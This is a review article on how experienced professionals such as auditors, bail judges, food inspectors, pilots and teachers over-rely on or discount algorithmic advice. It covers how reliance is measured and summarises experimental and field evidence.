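# Overreliance and Algorithm Aversion among Experienced Professional Reviewers

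## What overreliance and algorithm aversion mean and how they are measured

Overreliance means following a computer's advice when one should not, and algorithm aversion means giving advice too little weight because a computer produced it. Both problems occur among professional reviewers, trained people whose job is to judge cases or check other people's judgements, such as auditors, patent examiners, food inspectors, radiologists, judges and exam graders. Many now work with a program that assesses the same case and proposes an answer. A radiologist sees a box around a suspicious patch on a mammogram, and a judge receives a risk score with the defendant's file. A teacher opens an essay and finds a report that puts its "AI content" at 87%, a situation that *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* examines.

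Usually the program recommends and the person decides. Organisations often prefer this arrangement because it keeps a human in control, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The pair may also do better than either would alone, but only if the reviewer has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. For example, an auditor might clear a payment they would otherwise have questioned, because the software wrongly rated it low-risk. Under-reliance means keeping one's own wrong judgement when the AI advice is right, as when an auditor sees nothing odd in a payment and clears it although the software correctly flagged it.

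Both terms describe behaviour, which can differ from the trust people say they have. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) reported an experiment in which 26 British general practitioners used a simulated prescribing aid. Four of the doctors called the aid unreliable, but all four still changed some prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them changed right answers to wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

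### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it. It causes overreliance, but a reviewer can also over-rely without it, by checking a recommendation carefully and misjudging it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the term came from aviation research and that researchers later documented the same tendency in doctors who use decision software. Most writers repeat the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and is quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring.

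That definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a tax inspector opens a case against an honest firm because the software flagged it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. Omission errors are harder to attribute to the software because reviewers also miss problems without it, so a researcher has to show that the reviewer would have caught the problem unaided.

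Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. It can cause under-reliance, but so can overconfidence, haste, or sensible doubt about a tool that has failed before.

How often each failure occurs may depend on how much time and effort it takes to check whether an AI output is right. A grader can confirm in seconds that a student left a question blank, but a judge cannot check on the day of the decision whether a defendant will reoffend. Domain experience, meaning years of practice in the profession, may also matter. It is distinct from experience with AI tools, since a radiologist with thirty years of practice can be new to the software. Goddard therefore recorded the doctors' years of clinical work and their use of decision aids as separate variables.

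### Why the reviewer's own judgement matters

To classify a decision as overreliance or under-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the AI advised, what the reviewer finally decided, and what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. The last is needed because following wrong advice does not make the decision worse if the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. Rejecting right advice is also harmless if the reviewer has already reached the right answer, although this cannot happen on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting right advice means giving the wrong answer.

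In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) base their scheme on this requirement. They count only the cases in which the reviewer's first judgement differs from the AI's advice, and sort them into four outcomes.

| AI advice | Reviewer's own first judgement | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |
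| Right | Wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |

When a person's first judgement agrees with the advice, the final decision gives no evidence of reliance in either direction, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also stresses. Many studies ignore this limit. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used an older scheme that counts every wrong decision matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was already wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object to this scheme partly on ethical grounds, because they consider it worse for an AI to lead a competent doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to leave a wrong one uncorrected.

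Experimenters usually find out what a participant would have decided without advice by asking for a judgement before showing it. The participant then sees the advice and judges the case again. Psychologists developed this procedure, the judge-advisor design, to study advice between people, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review used a version of it. Goddard uses the term "negative consultation" for a right first judgement that turns wrong after the participant sees the advice, which is the most direct sign of overreliance.

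Asking people to write down an answer before they see the advice may make them think harder or cling to what they wrote. It also differs from how many workplace tools operate, which show the advice from the start. Researchers can instead compare groups or conditions. The study of teachers compared grading under a reported AI rate of 7% with grading under one of 87%, so any systematic difference could be attributed to the number. A comparison like this can show how far advice shifts judgements on average, but not on which essays a teacher would have been right without it.

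### Weight on advice

Many professional judgements are amounts, and a reviewer can move part of the way towards a recommended figure. For these, researchers use weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor thinks a company should set aside $200,000 for unpaid bills. The software recommends $300,000, and the auditor settles on $230,000. The weight is the auditor's $30,000 change divided by the $100,000 gap between the first estimate and the recommendation, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the auditor ignored the advice, and 1 means the auditor adopted it fully.

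*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the measure works poorly in edge cases. An auditor who responds to the recommendation by lowering the estimate to $190,000 gets a weight of −0.1, and one who overshoots to $320,000 gets 1.2. The weight can also be misleadingly large when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the software had recommended $202,000, a move to $206,000 would have produced a weight of 3, although the auditor barely changed the estimate.

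According to the same paper, if a person combines two estimates in proportion to how precise each seems, a weight of *w* implies that the advice seems *w* / (1 − *w*) times as precise as the person's own estimate. At a weight of 0.3, the auditor is treating the software's estimate as about 0.43 times as precise as the auditor's own. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the software and the auditor really are. The formula does not include the correct answer, so it cannot distinguish undue distrust of good advice from a sensible low weight on bad advice.

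A low weight does not show algorithm aversion either. People also discount advice from other people, because they know the reasons behind their own estimate and can only guess at the adviser's, or because they overrate their own judgment. The auditor who gives software a weight of 0.3 might give a colleague the same weight. To isolate aversion, an experimenter has to hold the advice fixed and change only its source. For example, half the auditors read that the $300,000 estimate came from an algorithm, and half read that it came from a colleague. If the colleague's estimate gets a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's gets 0.3, the gap of 0.2 measures aversion. If both get 0.3, the auditors discount advice equally from either source. If the colleague's gets 0.2 and the algorithm's gets 0.3, they prefer the algorithm.

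Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a preference for algorithmic advice in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Across their studies, participants made numerical forecasts, such as the chance of an international sanction or a song's place in the charts. Half then received advice attributed to "an algorithm", and half received the same advice attributed to "a person" (Boston University's summary, *Algorithm Appreciation*). The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on it less than lay people did. An experiment that compares an algorithm with the participant's own opinion mixes distrust of algorithms with attachment to one's own judgment. Professional reviewers nearly always face that choice at work.

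### One reviewer, 1,000 files

Overreliance and under-reliance can occur together, as in this invented example. A reviewer makes a yes-or-no decision on 1,000 files, each with an AI recommendation.

The AI is wrong on 100 files. Working alone, the reviewer would be right on 80 of these and wrong on 20. With the AI's advice on screen, the reviewer accepts its wrong answer on 40 of those 80.

The AI is right on the other 900. The reviewer would get 150 of these wrong without the advice, but gets 60 of those right because of it and is still wrong on 90.

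Without advice, the reviewer makes 20 + 150 = 170 errors. With advice, the reviewer makes 20 + 40 + 90 = 150 errors, of which 40 come from over-reliance and 90 from under-reliance. The advice helps a little, but the AI alone makes 100 errors.

Guo and colleagues warn that in several published experiments with the same pattern of totals, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations. Someone who saw only the three totals would probably conclude that the reviewer should listen to the AI more, an inference they also describe. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies only compare the joint result with the human alone and never count either failure.

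Counting only overreliance can be just as misleading. If the reviewer adopted every recommendation, overreliance would double from 40 files to 80, but total errors would fall from 150 to 100. Reliance and decision quality are different quantities, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that the literature often conflates them. A reviewer who could always tell which of the two judgements was right would still make 20 errors, the fewest possible from choosing between them.

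Rates of agreement are even less informative, because they include files on which the reviewer already agreed with the AI. The reviewer's final decisions match the AI's on 870 files, or 87%, but on 770 of those the reviewer started with the same answer. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only over files where the two initially disagree. Here there are 230 such files, and the reviewer went with the AI on 100 of them, or 43%. Guo and colleagues then compare that share with the share on which an ideal Bayesian decision-maker would go with the AI.

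### The choice of denominator

The 40 harmful switches and the 90 uncorrected errors can each yield very different headline rates.

| Divide by | Overreliance (40 files) | Under-reliance (90 files) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files | 4% | 9% |
| Files on which the AI was wrong (100) or right (900) | 40% | 10% |
| Files on which the reviewer had a chance to make the error (80 or 150) | 50% | 60% |

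A software vendor could report that its tool misled the reviewer in 4% of cases, and a critic could report that it did so in half the cases where it could have, both truthfully. Overreliance also looks four times as common as under-reliance in the middle row but less common in the other two.

Published figures differ in the same way. In Goddard's study, doctors worked through 520 cases with advice that was right 70% of the time, and they changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases. But they had started with a right answer in only 50.4% of cases, so they abandoned about one in ten of their right answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, separates cases by whether the AI was right. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. These are net changes, so any switches from wrong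 to right would offset some of the switches from right to wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues measured overreliance and under-reliance as shares of the cases where each error was possible. About 200 lay participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a real text classifier. Without explanations of its advice, participants who were initially right switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and those who were initially wrong rejected right advice 70% of the time. Explanations reduced under-reliance to 61% and left overreliance about the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise found that explanations did not help people override wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them. The 40% is not directly comparable with the 72% of right answers that the hotel-review participants kept when the advice was wrong, because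 it is a share of all wrong recommendations, including any where the participant had no right answer to keep.

The number of harmful switches also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time, but the experimenters chose reviews so that half the advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. Suppose the invented reviewer's skill stays fixed, and the reviewer still makes a harmful switch at half the opportunities. The reviewer then makes 4 harmful switches in 1,000 files (0.4%) if the AI is wrong on 10 of them, and 200 (20%) if it is wrong on 500. That rate of switching per opportunity may well change when errors are rare, and an experiment with frequent errors cannot measure the change.

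## Evidence that experienced professionals discount algorithmic advice

The claim that experts undervalue algorithms is much older than AI tools. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgement with statistical rules that combine the facts of a case by a fixed formula. Both were used to forecast outcomes such as a patient's recovery or a prisoner's conduct on parole. In all of the about 20 studies that had compared the two by then, the formula matched or beat the clinician, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

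Later studies mostly had similar results. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface to the book, which cites a review of 136 studies. Clinicians did better than statistical prediction in no more than 5% of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in *Science* in 1989 that one reason is that a formula always draws the same conclusion from the same facts, while a tired or distracted clinician may not. They also reported that clinicians who could overrule a formula saw too many exceptions, and their changes introduced more errors than they corrected.

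Clinicians resisted Meehl's findings, but for decades the evidence of this was anecdotal, and no one ran an experiment. Logg and colleagues trace the anecdotes to the discussion section of Meehl's book, which describes experts reacting sceptically to the findings. Other researchers told similar stories, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later wrote that clinical psychologists had met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". These stories are about how clinicians felt about research that ranked their skill below a formula's, and someone can resent that research and still use a formula's advice on a particular patient.

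The first experiments gave mixed results. People who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. But people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought an "expert system" had produced it. Neither experiment tested professionals judging cases in their own field.

### Distrust of algorithms or confidence in oneself

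Logg and colleagues tested lay people first, then professionals. In most of their experiments, the "algorithm" was an average of many people's estimates, so they could truthfully attribute the same number to either an algorithm or people. The table shows how strongly lay people preferred algorithmic advice on three tasks.

| What lay participants estimated | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on the same advice from people |
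|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' places in the next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The gaps in the first and third rows are a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but it got 0.11 less.

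The test of expertise compared 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 lay people recruited from an online platform. Everyone estimated the weight of a man in a photograph and then the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw advice from a person or group, or from "an algorithm", and answered again. The advice on the three events came from a public forecasting tournament.

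Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 0.3 or so that people typically give to advice. Professionals and lay people differed by 0.60 standard deviations in the overall weight they gave to advice. The algorithm label also mattered less to professionals, but this interaction was much smaller, at 0.23, and statistically significant (p = 0.025).

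Discounting the advice seems to have made the professionals less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored the three probability forecasts with the Brier score, an error measure that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident forecast of the wrong outcome. The lay people were more accurate than the professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the two groups were about equally accurate when it was labeled as coming from people.

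That result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on three events, and the advice was badly off on one of them. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and a government imposed them on 29 December 2016. The advice's average Brier score across the three events was about 0.68, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. With three other events, ignoring the advice might have reduced accuracy more, or not at all.

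"Algorithm aversion" is also a questionable label for the professionals' behaviour, because they discounted advice from people too. They seem to trust their own judgment over any adviser's. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same pattern, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

Another of their experiments shows that self-confidence can easily be mistaken for distrust of algorithms. They asked 403 lay people to choose which estimate of airline traffic should determine a cash bonus. Among those choosing between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model's and their own. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's.

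An organisation that wants its experts to use good advice might benefit from presenting an algorithm's output as a colleague's opinion if the experts dislike algorithms, but this will change nothing if they discount everyone's advice.

People can prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. In a follow-up with 671 lay participants, some learned that an algorithm had based its advice on 314 people's estimates. They should have adopted the advice almost entirely, since one person's guess adds little to an average of 314, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34. Others received advice from one randomly chosen person and gave it a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 was appropriate. Participants thus gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but underweighted it by a larger margin.

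### Auditors who feel their skills losing value

Experiments on auditors come closer to isolating aversion, because they keep the adviser's conclusion the same and vary only how heavily the adviser relied on AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments for a professional readership. It is based on the same team's 2025 working paper, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, which *Contemporary Accounting Research* has since published under a different subtitle. According to *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026), the participants were experienced auditors in the Netherlands who worked with pen and paper in supervised sessions.

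The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their weakest skills and others about their strongest.

The auditors then read an audit case that seemed unrelated. A client's management had valued an asset using an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts expected future income into a value today. A rate that is too low overstates the asset's value. A valuation specialist advised the auditors that the rate was aggressive. Some auditors read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI, and others read that the specialist had relied on it less. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in both versions, and no real AI tool was involved.

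Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and they rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as poorer. Auditors who had written about their strengths showed no such discount. The specialist was warning that a value was inflated, and auditors who discounted the warning became more willing to accept management's figure, the opposite of what professional scepticism requires.

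A general reluctance to take advice cannot explain these results, since it would have lowered the weight auditors gave to both versions of the specialist. Overconfidence also explains them poorly, because reminding overconfident auditors of their strengths should have made them discount the advice more. Doubts about the technology seem an unlikely explanation too, since a short essay about one's own abilities would probably not remove them. Such doubts are common, however. In one industry survey, 88% of auditors thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement.

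Peecher and colleagues instead propose that senior auditors find fault with AI-based advice to protect themselves, because it feels like a sign that their own expertise is becoming obsolete. Firms keep telling auditors that digital skills are the future, and many senior auditors consider those skills their weakest.

The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors reminded of their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did. This may be because many auditors already feel inadequate on an ordinary working day, as the researchers suspect, or because self-praise temporarily makes people unusually open to advice. The auditors judged the case immediately after writing, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts in an office.

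### Overrides at work

Experiments with invented cases don't establish what professionals do when the decision is real. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a trial in a large US city, which in February and March 2016 tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants its health inspectors should visit. One algorithm just averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and also used data from the review site Yelp.

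The inspectors first ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, which gave the researchers a record of their unaided judgement. Each inspector then received a list that mixed their own top choices with the algorithms' in random order, and the city asked them to visit the restaurants in the order listed.

Nearly every inspector favoured their own picks over the algorithms'. Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only the machine-learning model had ranked that high and 29% of those that only the simple average had. Yet the restaurants that only inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 violation points, on a scale that gives serious violations more weight, and those that either algorithm had picked averaged about five points more. One extra "food-borne illness risk factor", such as poor refrigeration, adds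 five points.

Algorithm aversion is an unlikely cause here. The city told inspectors that its data team had used data to find restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had ranked them, and inspectors reportedly liked the idea. Glaeser and colleagues found some signs that inspectors followed their own rules of thumb. For example, the restaurants that inspectors prioritised were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those chosen by the two algorithms.

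The researchers also interviewed officials in other cities. In one department that offered inspectors algorithmic recommendations, 39% of its 36 inspectors never used them. Mid-career inspectors were the most likely to use them. Six of the 7 inspectors with six to nine years in the department did so, compared with 4 of the 7 newest and 5 of the 10 who had been there more than 12 years. These groups are so small that a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

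Bail judges also overrule algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States that was among the first to give its judges a computed risk score. The score predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and it comes with a recommendation to release or detain.

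The judges frequently release defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining and detain others whom it recommends releasing. But the recommendations do influence them. Release rates drop sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain, and *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election follow recommendations to detain more often just before the vote.

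### When an override adds something

Overriding a formula can be the right decision. In Meehl's famous example, a formula correctly gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, since it has no data on broken legs and the injury is strong evidence that he will stay at home.

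Angelova and colleagues call this kind of knowledge private information, meaning facts available to the decision-maker but not to the algorithm. For example, a judge might learn in court that a defendant has begun treatment for addiction. Such a fact improves the decision only if it predicts the outcome and the judge gives it about the right weight. A defendant's confident manner is also private information, but if it has nothing to do with reoffending, a judge who is swayed by it makes a worse decision.

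Professionals may also override an algorithm because they have goals that it does not include. The inspectors' most common explanation for their choices was that the list did not account for distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that a restaurant the algorithm had picked was often closer than the one the inspectors visited next. The inspectors also did not concentrate on overdue inspections. The restaurants they visited had gone an average of 181 days since the last inspection, only slightly longer than the 172 days for those they skipped.

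In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors overrode the rankings partly to serve other goals, but did not do much better on those goals overall.

Bail decisions are a clearer test because judges may legally consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct before trial. They are also supposed to release most defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm for a legitimate reason therefore either claims to predict that risk better than the algorithm does or prefers to release more or fewer people overall.

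### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to check whether the judge predicts better than the algorithm, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Comparing the people a judge released with those the judge detained does not help, since the detained had no chance to miss a court date.

The inspection results have a similar problem. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and they may have recognised the dirtiest of the algorithms' picks and skipped the cleaner ones. That would mean the inspectors' own choices produced part of the algorithms' advantage. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ranks of the visited restaurants, and found no sign that inspectors had taken only the top of the algorithms' lists. But the ranks were based only on the algorithms'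 data, so this check could not detect whether inspectors had used other information, such as having noticed rubbish piling up behind a restaurant. The researchers accept that the unvisited restaurants may have been much cleaner.

Angelova and colleagues could compare judges because the city assigned cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others.

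A fair comparison between a judge and an algorithm first has to match their release rates, because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. A judge who releases 70% of defendants therefore has to be compared with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores. But every judge detained some of the defendants in that lowest-scoring 70%, so there is no record of what those defendants would have done if released.

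The researchers estimate the missing part from the differences between judges. Suppose, using invented figures, that when judges release 80% of this low-scoring group, 12% of those released commit misconduct, and when judges release 90%, 13% do. Extending the line to a judge who releases the whole group, which leaves no one missing, gives 14%. This is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released them all. If the judge who releases 70% of all defendants sees misconduct from 17% of those released, that judge's overrides have added three percentage points.

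The estimate depends on how Angelova and colleagues extended the line beyond the most lenient judges, but they got similar results with several methods of extending it and several definitions of misconduct, including one that counted only new violent crimes.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, with no change in the number of people released. The version for the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% and 10%.

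These figures show that most of the judges trusted their own predictions more than their record justified. Because the figures measure the combined effect of each judge's overrides, they do not show which individual overrides were wrong. They also do not show algorithm aversion, since the study did not compare the algorithm with a human adviser.

The judges who beat the algorithm were similar to the other judges in years of experience, demographics and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, which suggests that the successful judges did better because of how they interpreted facts outside the file.

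The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the file alone. The successful judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, so whatever they used beyond the file was helping, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and the others said they gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unconnected low-risk defendants, and misconduct among the people they released did not detectably fall.

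## Evidence that experienced professionals let AI errors stand

The bail judges and health inspectors who overrode their algorithms mostly trusted themselves too much. Experienced professionals also make the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong output even when the evidence against it is clearly visible. Some of the earliest experiments on this tested pilots in flight simulators. Pilots do not review files, but much of their work in a highly automated aircraft is checking whether a computer is right.

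### Pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports on simulated flights by professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation was conventional flight software, not AI in today's sense. The pilots could make a commission error in some events and an omission error in others.

The commission error involved a false warning message about an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other indicators they could use to confirm a fire. When the message appeared, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone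 was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

That answer shows that the pilots, at least once they had time to reflect, did not think they should treat every fire warning as real. This weakens the defence that they were right to do so because ignoring a real fire is so dangerous. But a fire is unusually alarming, so the result cannot show how often pilots would obey a false message about something less urgent.

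It also does not show how many would have made the mistake without the computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Mosier and others that did include this comparison. In it, a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. A quarter of pilots might have made the error anyway, and the automation seems to account for the other 50 percentage points.

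When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, Mosier and colleagues found that they often "remembered" signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. For example, a pilot who has shut down an engine might sincerely recall a high temperature reading that would have accompanied a real fire. An organisation that audits its reviewers by asking what evidence they relied on may therefore receive honest accounts of evidence that never existed.

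The pilots also made omission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing the 1998 study, report that experienced pilots were more prone to these than inexperienced ones. All of the pilots flew for a living, but the more experienced ones may have differed in other ways, such as age or training, so the result does not show that experience made them less watchful.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main analysis, and it may just mean that careful people also feel accountable.

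### The same events without a computer

*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The other half had no aid, which provided the comparison needed to attribute omission errors to automation. The experimenters said that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes was not.

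The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On another six occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Yet the aid improved the students' overall performance, because they gained more when it was right than they lost when it was wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so they did hardly better than if they had followed it every time, even though the instruments on the same screen were perfectly reliable.

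The aid announced 94% of events, but the students believed, on average, that it announced only 81%. They gave a similarly low estimate of how often its instructions were right. Their belief that it missed about one event in five gave them good reason to watch the gauges, but they mostly failed to do so. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task.

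A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some common remedies. The average student or crew followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must verify every instruction each had no significant effect. Teaching students about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Skitka adds that professional pilots still made these errors in a parallel simulation with two-person crews.

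A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, also found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. Researchers had long attributed the bias to divided attention, which would be a reason to doubt that the cockpit results carry over to auditors or radiologists, who, unlike pilots, usually judge one case at a time.

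### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave a single, easy checking task to 1,339 working teachers in Greece, who had taught for about 20 years on average. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in a subject they taught, already marked 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to read that either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had given it. They had set the mark themselves and used no real AI grader, but they checked with ChatGPT-4o that such systems make comparable errors.

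The teacher had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teacher then entered a mark, and Goulas and colleagues measured its distance from the fair mark, which they call the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

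| Error in the mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. That is 22% of the gap under the colleague label, and the researchers emphasise this figure. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%.

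By either measure, the wrong mark affected teachers' marking more than whether it was attributed to a colleague or an AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark left an average of 46% of the original error uncorrected, compared with 53% for those who thought an AI had set it. These averages could come from teachers who chose a mark about halfway between 5 and 8, or from some who accepted the 5 and others who corrected it fully.

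For lenient errors, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh errors, so this result alone does not show that the label had no effect. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions.

On average, when a mark was too lenient, teachers left 60% or more of the original error in place, whether the mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague. They corrected lenient marks about as much under either label, and the remaining error was smaller for harsh marks. The researchers describe teachers as sceptical of lenient AI marks and write that they override them and return to the fair grade, which is a stronger statement than these averages support.

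Every teacher saw a mark before grading the work, so some of the gap may come from ordinary grading habits, such as reluctance to give anyone a 2. But those habits should have been the same under both labels.

### Low opinions of the AI

After grading, the teachers rated the source of the first mark, either an AI or a colleague, on scales from −5 to +5. They rated the AI much less favourably than the colleague. They considered it less able in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Yet teachers who saw a harsh AI mark left more of the error in place than those who saw a harsh mark from a colleague.

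The teachers were also wary of AI grading in general. On the same scale, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.33. The title of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is misleading because the teachers relied more on the AI's harsh mark but said they trusted the AI less.

Goulas and colleagues try to explain the deference with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a label's effect passes through an intermediate belief. It combines how much the AI label changes the belief with how the belief is related to the mark. For harsh errors, the perceived ability of whoever set the mark accounted for an estimated 73% of the label's effect, and perceived responsibility for 47%. The shares exceed 100% in total because the researchers analysed each belief separately and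 the beliefs overlap. Perceived fairness, good intentions and the teacher's understanding of the reasons for the mark did not explain a significant part.

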